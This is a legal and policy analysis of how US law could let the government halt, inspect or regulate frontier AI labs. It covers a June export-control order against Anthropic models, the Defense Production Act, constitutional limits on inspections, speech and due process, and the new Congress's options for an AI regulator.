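The June export-control order against Anthropic is the strongest example of the government applying an existing law to a new AI model. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single firm that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

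For two weeks, the government claimed authority over who could use a model inside the company that built it. A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The department revoked the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) notes that the department reserved the right to revisit the matter.

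Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies several weaknesses in the legal basis:

- In January 2025 Commerce extended export controls to models' weights, under a rule that the Trump administration then chose not to enforce. But it had never treated a model itself as controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. A pending bill would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks the power now.
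- One of the regulations in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The department had never used it to require a licence for every foreigner everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted decisions under the export-control law from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. A challenger can still argue that the department went beyond what the statute allows or violated the Constitution.

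Even if the directive was lawful, export control is a poor substitute for a halt power because it depends on the user's nationality rather than on what the model might do. A lab could have let its American staff keep running a dangerous research agent throughout June. Anthropic itself called that month for a different law, under which government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent statutory process, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

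The Defense Production Act reaches further into a lab's internal work, at least for collecting information. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to require companies to report on the training of powerful models, the security of their weights and adversarial test results. The requirement covered companies that only intended to develop such a model, so it did not depend on release. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* describes the main legal objections to the order as weak, but notes that officials had normally used the power for one-off industry surveys, not continuing reports. Ball and Frazier doubt that the act would authorize compulsory testing.

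The same act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects the companies from antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. The institute suggests that labs could use such an agreement to set a pace for larger training runs. Congress last renewed the act in 2019 for six years, so any new order would depend on a later renewal.

The institute's short answer is that existing powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims authority over a question of great economic and political importance, and licensing the training of AI models would surely be such a question.

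### When inspectors need a warrant

Even if Congress clearly authorized inspections, the Constitution could still limit them. The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a company's premises over its objection.

Inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a crime if they show that they chose the company under a neutral plan, for example one that visits every large lab twice a year. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still come as a surprise.

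The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no clear and significant danger to the public. A government lawyer could argue that training a frontier model does pose such a danger. But the industry has no long history of close regulation, and until Congress regulates it closely, inspectors would be legally safer with a warrant.

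Officials who want records rather than entry can issue a subpoena without a warrant, but the company must have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. That could delay officials by days in an emergency. A law could shorten the delay by sending disputes to a designated judge with a 24-hour deadline.

A law could also make consent to inspection a condition of registering as a frontier developer, much as nuclear plant operators accept resident inspectors as a condition of their licence. Using private auditors would not necessarily avoid Fourth Amendment limits. The Supreme Court has treated drug tests by private railways as government searches when federal rules required them, and the same reasoning might apply to an auditor that the law requires a lab to hire.

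In June 2026, the Supreme Court widened privacy protection for people whose data a company holds. According to Lau and colleagues, it held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they made Google hand over location data for phones near a crime. The ruling should matter little for an inspector who reads the logs of a lab's research agents, but rather more if those logs contain customers' private conversations.

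### Whether a halt would restrict speech

A lab might argue that an order to stop training a model violates the First Amendment, since models produce language and courts have recognised computer code as a form of speech. The argument has some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects the source code of encryption software. The Supreme Court has also struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, which shows that a burden on the means of producing speech can count as a burden on speech.

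The counterargument is that the government would be restricting what a machine does, not what anyone says. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order concerned the program's function. Courts usually accept such a rule if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, though it assumed that the law burdened speech.

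Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death. The argument that output is speech is weakest for models used only internally. An agent that rewrites training code, for example, has no audience, and its developer is not using it to express a view.

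The legality of a halt would depend heavily on the reason for it. An order to stop running a model because it can break into power stations concerns the model's abilities, but an order that followed complaints about the model's politics would face the strictest review, and a court would probably strike it down. A lab that suspected a political motive would want the government's internal records, which is a good reason to require officials to write down their evidence before they act.

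Reporting duties raise a different speech question, because they force a company to say something. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. A duty to report facts, such as computing power, incidents and test results, should be easier to defend than a duty to give an opinion on a disputed risk. Requiring confidential reports to a regulator is probably also legally safer than requiring public statements.

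### What a halted company is owed

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a company's property without due process, which normally means notice and a hearing first. In an emergency, officials may act before the hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a mine at once if it posed an imminent danger. The mining company could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days.

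Longer waits can also be lawful. In 1988 the Court accepted a process in which a suspended bank official might wait 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already charged him with a crime, which gave an independent reason to think the suspension was justified. The FRONTIER Act's provisional halt of up to 45 days falls between these cases, and no independent body like a grand jury has to find grounds for it first. A finding from a licensed verifier before the halt would make the order easier to defend.

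Secret evidence creates another difficulty, especially if the NSA did the testing. In 2014, after a presidential order made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farms near a Navy site, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. A lab ordered to halt could expect at least the same right. If the government's whole case rested on a classified benchmark, the lab might learn very little unless Congress arranged for cleared lawyers to see the classified evidence.

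Fines may require a jury trial. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the SEC could not impose penalties for fraud through its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. An AI regulator that tried to impose fines of millions of dollars a day without going to court would invite the same challenge. It would have a stronger legal position if it issued safety orders itself and sought fines in court.

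### What the new Congress could create

Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in January, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republicans in the House.

Several current and incoming members of Congress want a new regulator. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, proposes an independent AI safety agency. Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, prefers a testing process that NIST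 would lead.

Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, thinks Congress isn't ready to choose. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, companies and independent experts to recommend what powers the government needs and how quickly to build them. Its first report would be due in six months. Baird would require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews without waiting for the commission. Six months is quick for a commission, but a lab could build two new models in that time.

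A bill to create an investigation board looks easier to pass than one to create a regulator. Markey's proposal and the ROOT CAUSE Act come from different parties, and neither would let officials stop a company's work. Trump might sign such a bill, or Congress might attach it to a defence or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto. More money for CAISSI could be approved the same way.

A power to halt internal development would be harder to get and to take back. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to reduce an agency's power, because a president would probably veto a bill that weakened his own power. If the commerce secretary misused an emergency power over AI, the members who had voted for it could be unable to repeal it. If the original law set an expiry date, the power would end unless Congress renewed it.

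Congress can also do some things without the president's signature. The House can set up a select committee on AI by its own vote, and the committee could subpoena a lab's records on unreleased models. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, did not rule this out in October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position on one.

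A House committee could question OpenAI's engineers about the alerts they received in June, but it could not order the company to change anything. If a lab defied a subpoena, the House could hold it in contempt, and the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, would decide whether to prosecute.
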